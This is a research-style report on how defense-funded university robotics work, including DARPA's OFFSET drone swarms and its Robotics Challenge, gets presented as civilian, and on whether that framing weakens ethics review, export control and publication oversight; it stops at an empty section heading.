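# Defense-funded robotics research presented as civilian, and the effect on oversight

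## Military money in robotics research and the checks on it

Military agencies pay for a large part of the research that American universities do on robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. The public often hears the results described in other terms, such as a machine that searches collapsed buildings, a better artificial leg or a piece of pure science. Civilian framing means describing military-funded research by its humanitarian, commercial or purely scientific uses, whether or not the description is accurate. It matters because some of the checks that governments and universities place on research may depend on what a project is for or who pays for it. "Oversight" here means ethics review, export control (the law on passing sensitive technology to foreigners) and the rules on publishing. The question is whether civilian framing has weakened any of these checks.

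### Who pays

The US Department of Defense accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Since September 2025, the department has also used the name Department of War.

University roboticists deal mostly with four Defense Department offices. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research make grants to outside scientists on behalf of their services. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk military research for the whole department and also runs prize competitions, such as the driverless-vehicle races of the 2000s. All four publish calls for research proposals, known as solicitations, and researchers compete for the money.

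The Defense Department sorts its research budget by type of work, using codes 6.1 to 6.8. Code 6.1 is basic research, done without a specific application in mind. Code 6.2 is applied research, aimed at meeting a known military need. Code 6.3 is advanced technology development, in which engineers build and test components. The higher codes cover prototypes, full development, management, upgrades to equipment already in service, and software. The department calls codes 6.1 to 6.3 its science and technology budget, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $18.9 billion for fiscal 2025, or 13% of military research and development.

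A single technology can appear under several codes. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) is the line-by-line research request that goes to Congress with the president's budget. For fiscal 2027, it lists Army requests of $22.9 million at 6.2 for applied research on "launched effects", small drones released from an aircraft or vehicle, and $33.1 million at 6.3 for the same technology. The request for a robotics development line at 6.4 is $20.3 million.

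The table below shows who holds the basic research money. The 2024 column comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, and the 2027 column from the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The small remainder belongs to the Space Force, which had about $35 million in 2024.

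| Account | Main source of university grants | Basic research, fiscal 2024 | Basic research, fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Army Research Office | $561 million | $396 million |
| Navy | Office of Naval Research | $664 million | $525 million |
| Air Force | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | $567 million | $387 million |
| Defense-wide | DARPA and other agencies | $802 million | $800 million |
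| Whole department | | $2,628 million | $2,145 million |

The three services' programs would shrink by a fifth to a third, while the defense-wide account would stay almost level. The request for all military research and development rises from $210.4 billion in 2026 to $343.7 billion, so basic research would be about 0.6% of the total. These are requests, and Congress sets the final amounts.

### How much reaches universities

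The official figures on university research spending come from an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, an office inside the National Science Foundation. Its *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026) shows that universities spent $64.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024. The Department of Defense provided $10.2 billion of that, and its share of the spending was up 12.5% in dollars from the year before. In 2014, the defense figure was $4.9 billion, slightly less than universities received from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science outside medicine. It has since more than doubled, before adjusting for inflation, and now exceeds the foundation's $7.2 billion.

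The Department of Defense provides 16 percent of federal money for university research, but its share is much larger in the fields where roboticists work. In 2024 it paid for $5.5 billion of the $12.2 billion in federally funded university engineering research and $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion in computer science, close to half in each. Its overall share is lower because more than half of the federal total comes from the health department and goes mostly to the life sciences. The survey has no separate line for robotics, so the military share of robotics research can't be calculated from it.

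The total also combines spending at ordinary campus laboratories, with their professors and doctoral students, and at large units that universities run largely for the military. Johns Hopkins University's $4.1 billion of research spending, the highest in the country, includes $2.55 billion at its Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mainly for defense agencies and NASA. At Penn State, defense money rose by $43.8 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year while total research spending rose by only $32.2 million, so spending from all other sources must have fallen. Penn State (2026) attributes the growth chiefly to its Applied Research Laboratory, which the Department of Defense largely funds. The survey's 2025 edition was out by late November 2026, and the University of Texas at Austin advertised its fourth place in defense research. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National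 Science Foundation* (2026) puts the university's defense-funded research at $393 million, close to half of its federal total.

Most of the defense money that universities spend comes from applied research, later development or military medical programs rather than from the basic research budget. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reported that universities spent $1.6 billion of the Defense Department's $2.8 billion basic research budget in fiscal 2021. Universities' total defense-funded spending that year was $7.4 billion. Basic research was therefore roughly one dollar in five, although the $1.6 billion and $7.4 billion figures come from different counts with slightly different fiscal years.

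### Three civilian descriptions

Some defense-funded research is presented as civilian through its humanitarian purpose. The Army's research budget includes a line titled "Humanitarian Demining" (code 6.3), with $36.3 million for fiscal 2026 and a request of $7.6 million for 2027. The title is accurate, and clearing old minefields saves lives, but machines that find buried mines for civilians can also find them for infantry.

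The label "basic research" can also obscure a military purpose, because it describes the researcher's aim and not the sponsor's. Basic research is supposed to have no specific application, but for 2027 the Army requests $64 million at code 6.1 for "Electronic Warfare Basic Research". Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and radars. A mathematician with a grant to study signals in noise may have no use in mind, while the Army officials who chose the topic do.

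The third description is "dual use", a label for technology with both civilian and military applications. Arkin and Sukhatme, two university roboticists, apply it to DARPA's driverless-vehicle races in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2015), a position paper for a computing research association. They credit the races with major advances in civilian self-driving cars. They also describe a military use, unmanned supply convoys, and see a "clear synergy" between the two. "Dual use" is the most candid of the three descriptions because it acknowledges a military use, but it doesn't indicate whose needs set the specifications or which use is close to working.

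An accurate description of research can omit the sponsor's reason for funding it, sometimes without undermining any rule. Robotic prostheses are a mild example. Arkin and Sukhatme list them among the military's applications, for wounded soldiers, but civilian amputees need much the same prosthetic legs.

### Critics and defenders

Critics argue that such descriptions hide military ends from the public and from the scientists themselves. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) take up the claim, from a 2024 study of the department's grant calls, that "basic research" works as a "moral shelter" because scientists can feel far from weapons while their grants tie them to a military program. They are equally wary of "dual use", which they say emerged in the United States in the 1980s as a strategy for managing and expanding military innovation. On this view, a technology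 becomes dual use because civilian and military people build it together, not only because of its possible applications. They add that the stakes are rising, since the potential value of the department's AI-related spending went from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. Potential value is a ceiling, and actual spending can be much lower. They advise refusing military money where possible.

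The two AI researchers in Montreal argue from an openly stated moral position, and their evidence about grant calls is second-hand. Their argument is strongest on how funding shapes a field and the consciences of the people in it. They give no example of a law or a committee that failed because someone had called a project civilian.

Defenders of this research reply that its civilian benefits are real and its sponsor is publicly named. Arkin and Sukhatme openly say that the Pentagon wants autonomous machines to let one soldier do the work of many, let soldiers see and strike from farther away, and reduce casualties on their own side. They also list unresolved worries, including the safety of noncombatants and the possible use of the machines by police at home. They cite driverless cars and delivery drones as evidence that the rest of society benefits. The public record supports the claim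 that the sponsor is named. The Department of War posts its research request online, and the University of Texas put its defense ranking near the top of a press release.

Their case also has weaknesses. Arkin and Sukhatme were asking for continued investment in their own field, and the drone deliveries they cited in 2015 were still only planned. More important, research with a public sponsor can have an undisclosed purpose. The last item in the Army's list of applied research lines is titled "Classified Programs" and has a request of $32.9 million, with no further description. (The Army's basic research list has no such item.) Readers of an ordinary grant acknowledgment learn that the Army funded the work, but may not learn why.

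The two sides largely agree on who funds the research. They disagree about how much researchers should tell the public beyond the sponsor's name, which is a moral question that budget data can't settle. Evidence can help answer the narrower question of whether describing the research as civilian changed what review boards, export officers or contract officers did.

### Fundamental research

US policy distinguishes between "basic" and "fundamental" research, though the terms mean the same thing in ordinary speech. The difference strongly affects what defense-funded scientists may publish.

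The legal term "fundamental research" dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from open university science. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded in 1982 that much technology had leaked, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. In response, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary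 research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

Under the policy, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government controls them through classification, meaning formal secrecy. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it makes the award, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. Officials may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

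Basic research is a budget category for work with no specific application in mind, while fundamental research is a policy category that depends on what happens to the results. An applied project can therefore be fundamental. For example, the Army's 2027 request for applied research includes $232 million for "Lethality Technology". If a university took some of that money, did unclassified work and published it freely, the work could meet the directive's definition of fundamental research despite its purpose. A basic research project falls outside the definition if the contract allows the sponsor to hold back the results.

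A program manager does not need to call a drone project basic or civilian to keep it free of publication limits, because applied military research can qualify as "fundamental" without being relabeled. This weakens one simple version of the critics' worry. It also means an outsider can learn little about the purpose of the work from the word "fundamental".

The protection has always had gaps. Soon after the directive came out, the commentary *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* identified a loophole in the text and its cover memorandum through which the administration could reassert control. The directive's exception for statutes also matters, since export control rests on statute. In 2008 the Department of Defense restated the policy to the military services and defense agencies, attached a copy of NSDD-189, and put an official in charge of monitoring compliance. The Association of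 American Universities posted the memorandum under the title *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The restatement suggests that contract officers had not always followed the policy.

### The checks and the trigger test

Each of the three checks protects someone different. In the United States, an institutional review board conducts ethics review and must approve research on human subjects. The board exists to protect the people who take part in a study, and its ordinary work does not cover people whom a finished robot might one day watch or shoot at.

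Export controls are meant to keep militarily useful goods and know-how from foreign governments and their proxies. The United States has two main regimes, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military items and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for dual-use items. Both can apply at universities, because showing controlled technical data to a foreign student can count as an export. Information from fundamental research, however, is generally not controlled.

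Publication rules determine who may hold back a paper. They serve two conflicting aims, protecting real secrets and keeping science open, and NSDD-189 is the main statement of how the US government balances them.

Each of these rules applies only when a particular fact triggers it, such as the project's funder, its stated purpose, the presence of human subjects or a limit on publication. For any project described as civilian, including each case below, the test has three questions: which fact triggers the rule, whether the description affects that fact, and whether a safeguard would have applied, or applied more strictly, if the researchers or their sponsor had called the work military.

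Suppose DARPA funds a university study in which twenty volunteers steer a walking robot, described as a tool for searching collapsed buildings, through a mock ruin. The study needs ethics review because it involves volunteers, so the board would still have to approve it if the team had called the machine a reconnaissance robot. The civilian description may be badly incomplete, but it has not weakened the ethics review.

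Suppose a contract officer sees "basic research" on a sensor project and leaves out the clause that would let the sponsor approve papers before publication, but would have included it if the proposal had mentioned missile guidance. Because that publication limit triggers the check, the description weakened the check, even if every word of the proposal was true.

A number of German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes only. Whether a clause restricts a project depends on the project's stated purpose, so the word "rescue" in a proposal bears directly on the decision. But if a university applies its clause so loosely that openly military projects also pass, the wording doesn't change the result.

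The last step, showing that the civilian framing changed oversight, is hard because nobody sees the same project reviewed twice under two descriptions. The best available evidence is a rule that explicitly depends on a project's purpose or funder, together with a record of what officials did under it. The next best is a pair of similar projects that were described differently. If the only evidence is suggestive wording in a press release or grant call, one can conclude at most that the framing could have mattered.

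## What grant calls and university funding records say

A defense-funded project usually enters the public record as a solicitation, before any researcher has applied for the money. If the Department of Defense presented robotics research as civilian from the outset, its solicitations would show this. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman searched thousands of these calls and found many that referred openly to war, including some labeled as basic research. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia took the idea of a "moral shelter" from this study.

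### How the study worked

The researchers started with 46,175 solicitations dated from late 2007 to late 2023 on Grants.gov, the US government's public site for grant opportunities. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents. Most of the discarded files held budgets, worksheets and similar material. Dropping the Word files posed the greatest risk of losing useful content, but most of them were instructions or templates, or repeated what was in the PDFs.

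Widder and colleagues used software to help them decide what to read. They loaded the documents into a database that they could search by keyword, agency or date. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, so they could follow one program from edition to edition. They also built a topic model, a statistical method for sorting text by the words that tend to occur together, and set it to find 40 themes. Their findings come from close reading. They followed three recurring series of basic research calls and separately read a selection of the 101 DARPA documents that a search for "AI" returned.

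### Battlefield uses in basic research calls

The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is a Defense Department program that funds professors to do ambitious basic science. In the 2024 call, officials asked in bold type for "blue sky" research and quoted the department's definition of basic research, then required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. The program's aims included new military capabilities and students trained for the defense workforce. Under neuroscience, officials suggested research that could lead to brain-machine interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer, to help integrate soldiers with future AI agents.

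In the 2016 call's neuroscience topic, officials wanted brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later editions, they replaced that goal with the link between soldiers and AI. If they had valued medical language as a cover, they would probably have kept it.

Another basic research call concerned the "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of sensors, machines and other devices in combat. Officials wanted the network to act faster than humans can and to help military equipment survive. They classed the core of the program as basic research (budget code 6.1) but offered applied research funding (6.2) through an "Enhanced Program". A professor could therefore start on a scientific question and move to a military application without leaving the program.

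The Army Research Office issued a call asking historically Black colleges and universities for research on lidar, the laser ranging that many driverless vehicles use to map their surroundings, and listed artillery targeting as a possible use. The Air Force's munitions directorate wanted software that could learn from synthetic images and then recognize real targets. DARPA's 2010 "Mind's Eye" call was for a smart camera, to be carried on unmanned ground vehicles, that could report events such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint.

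Officials sometimes cite civilian robots in the calls as evidence that a technique works. In a 2020 call on machine learning, they cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads. Widder and colleagues object that no such cars had moved beyond trials in narrow areas at the time. The officials used a civilian product to argue for a military need, whereas the usual account is that military research produces civilian benefits.

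These examples show that a single document can carry the basic research label and describe an explicit battlefield use, but not how common this is. The paper describes its analysis as indicative rather than comprehensive, and it gives no count of the basic research calls that mention war. Its searches for AI and battlefield terms were also likely to turn up the more explicit documents. And a call describes what an agency hopes to fund. The paper acknowledges that investigating the contracts themselves would deepen the work, since a call that mentions artillery may end up paying for something with no obvious connection to it.

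The paper is openly critical of the military. Its acknowledgments thank Carnegie Mellon University for the enthusiasm for the military that largely inspired it, and one author, Gururaja, notes that military money partly supports his work. The quotations from the grant calls are valid evidence regardless of these views. The claim that the basic research label shelters scientists from moral questions is harder to establish from them, because it is about how scientists think and officials wrote the calls.

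### One drone swarm in five documents

A researcher who answers a call like these has presumably read its military purpose, and the university office that handles the application probably has too. A civilian description could mislead only people who see the later documents but not the call, such as a student who joins in the third year, a reporter, or a committee that works from a summary. The "basic research" label is there from the start, but any other civilian framing has to enter in the award abstract, the paper or the press release.

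Public documents from each stage of a DARPA program called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) make it possible to check this. DARPA paid teams to develop swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. Raytheon BBN, part of a major defense contractor, led one of the two main teams, and Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, was a principal investigator on it. The team's system was called CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics).

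SAM Daily's *OFFensive Swarm Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (2017) reprints the one-sentence public notice of the call. DARPA's program page, *OFFSET*, states the purpose more fully. Raytheon BBN received a contract rather than a grant, so the federal record has a one-line description instead of an award abstract. HigherGov, a commercial site, republishes that record as *N6600117C4067*. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Adams, Hamell and Walker, reports the team's findings on human workload. Oregon State University announced the paper in a press release.

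| Document | Source | Stated purpose | Civilian uses mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation notice | SAM Daily | A system for developing and combining new swarm tactics | None |
| Sponsor's program page | DARPA | Small infantry units using 250 or more robots in cities | None |
| Contract record | HigherGov | Research on command and control of swarm tactics | None |
| Paper's abstract | Adams and colleagues | Finding out whether one person can run a large mixed swarm on missions at Army training sites | None |
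| Press release | Oregon State University | A step toward using swarms economically in a range of roles | Wildland firefighting, package delivery, disaster response |

Civilian uses appear only in the press release, where they come in the second paragraph, followed by a quotation from Adams about delivery drones. DARPA appears in the fourth paragraph. That paragraph includes the word "Offensive" from the program's full name, and the next one mentions military training sites and the safety of American troops, so the university didn't hide the sponsor. But many readers stop before the fourth paragraph, and some people pass on only the top. IoT World Today put the civilian use in its headline, *Study Finds Single Operator Can Control 100+ Drones; Revolutionizing Disaster Response*. Oregon State University again asked about firefighting and parcels in the introduction to its podcast episode *How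 many robots can a single human supervise?*

The release also gives little detail about what the swarm did on its missions. A companion paper, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), gives more. It reports that the team brought 183 vehicles to the final exercise, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air, none costing more than about $3,900. Its example of a mission plan starts with surveillance, then locates a "verified hostile" and ends with neutralizing that person. The exercise was a game that served as a rehearsal for urban combat. DARPA had put up printed tags around the training site to stand for bombs, entrances and high-value targets, and a drone that came too close to the wrong tag had to fly back and wait for a "medic" to revive it.

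The opening of the release also describes the commander's workload more favorably than the paper does, stating that one person can supervise the swarm without undue workload. In the paper's abstract, Adams and colleagues report that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, although the commander completed the missions. The release mentions this near the end, adding that each spell lasted only a few minutes.

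Oregon State had described the same project quite differently at the start. Lundeberg (2017), in *OSU researcher part of DARPA grant for autonomous drone swarms*, opened with a drone system "to help the U.S. military in urban combat". Lundeberg is also credited with the later release, and the professor and project were the same. The descriptions differ because the university was announcing a military contract in 2017 and a scientific result later. The result does apply to civilian drones, since a parcel company that wants one employee to watch a hundred drones needs to know when that employee will be overloaded. The civilian description is accurate, but it replaced the purpose DARPA had paid for.

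DARPA sometimes borrowed civilian images. *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019), a DARPA article, compares robots surrounding an urban objective to a fire crew setting a boundary around a burning building. Firefighting is only an analogy there, and the article openly describes the military exercise. An OFFSET team began its paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), with search and rescue, damage assessment and farming, then stated that its own focus was military and that a swarm could take a soldier from controlling one machine to controlling more than 150.

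The press release came out after Raytheon's contract ended in January 2023 and after the journal accepted the paper that April, so its civilian wording can't have influenced any review of the contract or the decisions about funding and testing. The researchers didn't need a civilian description to publish either, since both Oregon State papers disclose the offensive program and its Army test sites. The release may have shaped what the public thought the research was for.

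### How other universities announce drone work

Penn State's *$12M grant to build animal-inspired sensing for autonomous drones and robots* (August 2026) identifies the US Army as the funder in its opening sentence, though its headline doesn't mention the military. The engineers are building a sensor that filters signals somewhat like a human ear or a locust's brain, so that a drone can make decisions without contacting a distant computer. They openly discuss hiding a drone's location and countering an adversary's decoys, and a Penn State institute director says the work will keep "our warfighters" safer.

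Military officials also use the animal comparisons, which could easily be mistaken for a scientific disguise. Widder and colleagues found calls in which officials presented octopuses, primates and living cells as models for computing. Penn State mentions the locust and the Army together.

The University of Connecticut's account of its drone research is less conclusive. Murray (2026), in *Advancing Drone and Robotics Research*, describes a project with RTX, Raytheon's parent company, and the helicopter maker Sikorsky to help groups of drones learn from one another. Murray lists uses in city traffic, inspection of large facilities, aerial photography, farming, and search and rescue. The list includes no military uses, which is noticeable because both companies are large military suppliers. However, Murray doesn't identify who is funding the project, and a defense company can do civilian work.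 Without an award record, the article is only a reason to ask about the funding.

### Tracing the money

The acknowledgments of a project's papers are a good place to start, because authors normally name the funder and give an award number there. The first six characters of a defense award number identify the office that issued it. N00014 is the Office of Naval Research, W911NF the Army Research Office, FA9550 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and HR0011 DARPA. The next two digits give the fiscal year, and the character after them gives the type of award, such as "C" for a contract or "1" for a grant.

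A contract number does not always identify the funder, because one agency often signs for another. The number on DARPA's call for its OFFSET program begins with HR0011, but Raytheon's contract number begins with N66001, the code of a Navy office. The budget account suggests DARPA's role, because it is the defense-wide research account rather than the Navy's. Acknowledgments also leave out the sponsor's reasons, and in fields such as computer vision the paper's wording may reveal little about the intended use.

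Anyone with the award number can look up the recipient, dates and amount on USAspending.gov, the government's public database of its contracts and grants. The OFFSET record is fairly typical. HigherGov's copy lists 14 bidders and shows the contract's potential value growing from $7.2 million to $18.5 million, of which the government committed $18.2 million. The record gives the purpose in a single line that refers to a statement of work, which isn't included. The contract clauses are also missing, so an outsider can't tell from the record whether the sponsor had a right to review papers before publication.

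The record lists "basic research" as the solicitation procedure, which describes how officials picked the winner. The contract's product code, AD92, is for applied defense research. Anyone who searched the database for basic research and took the label at face value would misclassify an offensive swarm program.

Subawards are the biggest gap in these records. The contract record lists Raytheon BBN as the awardee and Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the place of performance. A search for direct awards to Oregon State, a subcontractor, would therefore miss the contract, even though the university's own announcements credit the program. Federal databases list subcontracts separately, but those entries depend on what the main contractor reports.

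Grants.gov has the calls issued before grants are awarded, sometimes with revealing detail, but not the names of the winners. The Defense Department's research office lists it on a *Key Links* page as the site for grant opportunities, and lists USAspending for financial data on awards. Agencies have also used a separate site for contract opportunities, where OFFSET's notice appeared. A search of Grants.gov alone can therefore miss military robotics programs that run on contracts, as can the collection that Widder and colleagues used.

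A grant's abstract is the official summary of its purpose and the best public statement of it, so abstracts matter for the study of civilian framing. The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), the department's research library, used to offer a separate database of abstracts for unclassified grants. According to DTIC's *Products & Services*, it has since moved them into two general search tools, Minsky and Dimensions. The abstracts don't cover contracts, such as the one for OFFSET.

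Federal award databases don't include private gifts from arms companies or contracts from other countries' defense ministries. American universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education, but the reports contain little about the research. Funding also becomes harder to trace when a technology moves from a laboratory into a company, as happened with two firms that grew out of robotics work at the University of Pennsylvania. University reports can fill some of these gaps, but they usually give totals without listing the projects.

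### Two campuses

For New University's *Inside UC Irvine's growing ties to defense-funded research* (2026), student journalists at the University of California, Irvine, searched Defense Technical Information Center data and found 79 engineering grants worth just under $65 million since 2016, plus 16 in computer science worth just over $20 million. The university's research office gave them a much larger count of about 1,060 Department of Defense grants, subcontracts and other agreements. It also identified 124 projects that the department funded directly.

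These counts may cover different fields, years and units, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. Still, the gap between 124 and 1,060 suggests that much of the campus's defense work comes through a company or another university, and that a search for direct grants alone would miss most of it.

The journalists wrote that such projects were largely invisible to students. One of their examples, a system called TIPPERS, shows how this can happen even when a project's civilian and military purposes are both public, because students have to know where to look. TIPPERS combines signals from sensors in a building to work out where people are and how full each floor is, and it asks their permission before collecting personal data. DARPA, through a program called Brandeis, and the Air Force Research Laboratory gave it $5.2 million. Its full name emphasizes privacy, and a student could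 reasonably take it for a civilian tool for managing buildings. But the computer science school had published an article on the potential for monitoring soldiers, and the team demonstrated the system aboard a Navy destroyer in 2019.

Some researchers do not present their defense-funded work as civilian. Payam Heydari, who leads the campus's part in a military microelectronics program, told New University that "we have no choice but to advance the weaponries", though he also mentioned commercial uses of chips. An editorial in The Nation, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, called on universities to be more open about their Pentagon ties and to say how much campus research is classified. But much of its evidence comes from public statements by universities and the military, including the University of Dayton's description of an $88 million Air Force contract on autonomous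 aircraft, so the editorial is more persuasive as a call for debate than as a charge of concealment.

Carnegie Mellon University, a leading center of American robotics, reported that the Department of Defense provided 42% of its research funding, according to a March 2023 university presentation cited by Widder and colleagues. The current share may differ.

A 1988 Carnegie Mellon policy makes unrestricted publication the default. It allows restricted research in "semi-autonomous" units and, by exception, in academic departments. Whether a project counts as restricted depends on limits to publication, so calling a robot a rescue machine wouldn't remove a limit that the sponsor had written into the contract. An openly military project with no such limit would meet the default.

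The other is the distinction between "weapons" and "non-weapons" research, which came up in the computer science school's debate over the ethics of military funding. Widder and colleagues report that the second category included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university had not mounted weapons on it. A committee that barred weapons research under that definition could still approve work on a combat vehicle if someone else were to add the weapons.

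Crusher did not have to be presented as civilian, and Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering center listed the vehicle among its defense projects. The paper doesn't identify a committee that approved or refused any project because of the distinction between civilian and defense research, so any effect on oversight remains a possibility.

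## The DARPA Robotics Challenge and disaster relief

Civilian uses for the drone swarm that Oregon State University helped build were added late, in a press release. Something similar happened on a larger scale to DARPA's driverless-vehicle races, two Grand Challenges in the desert and an Urban Challenge in a mock city, held between 2004 and 2007. DARPA wanted self-driving vehicles so that military supply convoys would be less exposed to roadside bombs. *Robot to the rescue* (Pratt, 2013), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, states that aim plainly. Gill Pratt was the DARPA program manager for a later contest, the Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015.

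In 2004 no vehicle got farther than 7.3 miles along the 150-mile route. Five vehicles finished the 2005 course, and in 2007 the cars drove among moving traffic and obeyed traffic laws. A few years later, people were describing the races as the origin of self-driving cars, including Arkin and Sukhatme and DARPA itself. In 2014 DARPA's website for the Robotics Challenge described them as the first tests of "driverless vehicle technology" and did not mention military convoys. The civilian account became more prominent than the military one once carmakers took up the technology, though nobody had hidden the convoys.

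The races are a useful comparison because strong robotics departments entered them even though DARPA offered no humanitarian purpose. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went farthest in 2004. DARPA gave disaster relief as the purpose of the Robotics Challenge from the first document on.

### Fukushima and the military's relief mission

Pratt traces the contest to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the plant, workers went into the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand, but turned back when they reached their radiation limit. Over the following days, hydrogen built up and exploded.

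American companies sent robots, and DARPA worked out whether they would survive the radiation. The PackBot and the TALON, ground robots that a soldier could carry, and the T-Hawk, a small drone, were all military reconnaissance machines. Plant staff needed weeks to learn to operate them, and by then the robots could do little except survey the damage and measure radiation. Pratt writes that DARPA officials felt they had missed a significant opportunity.

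This account comes from the man who ran the program, and DARPA funded the research behind his article. It is still believable, because the tasks DARPA chose (opening a door, closing a valve, cutting through a wall) match what the Fukushima workers had been unable to do. Rescue robots are also hard to separate from military ones here, since the machines that went to Fukushima came from the battlefield.

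DARPA (2012) began its solicitation that April with the Defense Department's needs, explaining that the department's strategic plan called on the armed forces to conduct "humanitarian, disaster relief, and other operations". It then mentioned a global need for resilience against disasters, with Fukushima as a recent example, and the protection of infrastructure against terrorism. The solicitation openly presented disaster relief as something the military itself does, which press releases often don't do.

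Other passages concerned the military, not relief. Reviewers were to judge proposals on four criteria, the last of which was relevance to DARPA's mission of maintaining "the technological superiority of the U.S. military". In the launch announcement, which SpaceNews carried, DARPA's acting director, Kaigham Gabriel, did not mention combat, but he said that robots would be useful to the Defense Department if they offered "gains in either physical protection or productivity".

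DARPA also supplied a robot with military origins. According to DARPA's *Sole Source Intent Notice for Humanoid Robot Systems* (2012), Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts company, had developed a humanoid with the Army under a program called PETMAN (Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin), then built on that work for DARPA to make a more mobile robot, Atlas. DARPA planned to buy about eight identical humanoids from the company for the contest and give them to the best software teams. It published the notice two days after the solicitation, which also named PETMAN and Atlas, so a team that received an Atlas could easily have found out where it came from.

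### Tracks, money and tasks

Teams could enter by four routes:

- On Track A, DARPA paid up to five teams as much as $3 million each to build a robot and its software.
- On Track B, it paid up to twelve teams as much as $375,000 each to write software and try it in a simulated disaster.
- Track C teams did the same work as Track B at their own expense, with free cloud computing for up to 100 of them.
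- Track D teams built everything themselves and paid for it.

The six best teams from Tracks B and C would each get a robot and up to $750,000 more. Teams on Tracks C and D only had to register, not answer the solicitation. This matters for oversight because a team without a DARPA award doesn't sign DARPA's award terms.

The solicitation offered up to $34 million, exactly the total of a $2 million prize and the team payments if DARPA had filled every funded place. Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) puts the agency's investment at $96.6 million over three years. The overrun is smaller than these figures suggest, because the $34 million left out the supplied robots and the simulator. DARPA also added second and third prizes, which brought the prize money to $3.5 million.

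The tasks got easier as the contest went on. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* describes each change. The table compares the plan in the solicitation with what robots did at the finals.

| Planned in April 2012 | Run at the finals in June 2015 |
|---|---|
| Get into a utility vehicle, drive it and get out | Drive and get out, with the team loading the robot beforehand |
| Walk across rubble | No rubble between the vehicle and the door |
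| Remove debris blocking an entryway | Cross a floor with eight pieces of debris, or a path of cinder blocks |
| Open a door and enter a building | The same |
| Climb an industrial ladder and cross a walkway | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel with a power tool | Cut a small hole in a wall |
| Find a leaking pipe and close the valve near it | Turn the only valve on the course |
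| Replace a part such as a cooling pump | A surprise task: pull a switch on the first day, move a plug on the second |

Nothing in either column involves weapons, patrols or searching for people. But DARPA wanted robots that could keep working over a poor radio link, and it planned to favor teams that sent less data. Pratt attributes this to Fukushima, where steel and shielding blocked signals. Soldiers face the same problem when an enemy jams their radios, so the requirement fits either a civilian or a military purpose.

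### Results

More than 100 teams and individuals signed up for the simulated round DARPA held in June 2013. That December, 16 teams brought robots to the trials at a Florida racetrack. Schaft, a Tokyo company, scored 27 points out of 32, seven more than any other team. Google bought Schaft, which moved to the self-funded track and then withdrew to work on a commercial product.

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 12 American teams and 11 from Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Hong Kong. Three robots completed all eight tasks. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second with an Atlas, and Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center came third. Four teams scored nothing. Of the 11 finalists DARPA listed in June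 2014, only KAIST had no DARPA funding, so the agency's largest prize went to a team that had qualified for the finals at its own expense.

Many of the robots fell over, and only Carnegie Mellon's got up without help. Popular Science judged the contest a failure on its own terms, noting that the winner took nearly 45 minutes to do tasks a small child could do in ten. It added that DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles had gone just as badly. Whatever DARPA's motives were, the results show that nobody in 2015 was close to having a humanoid soldier or a humanoid rescuer.

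### The website and the press

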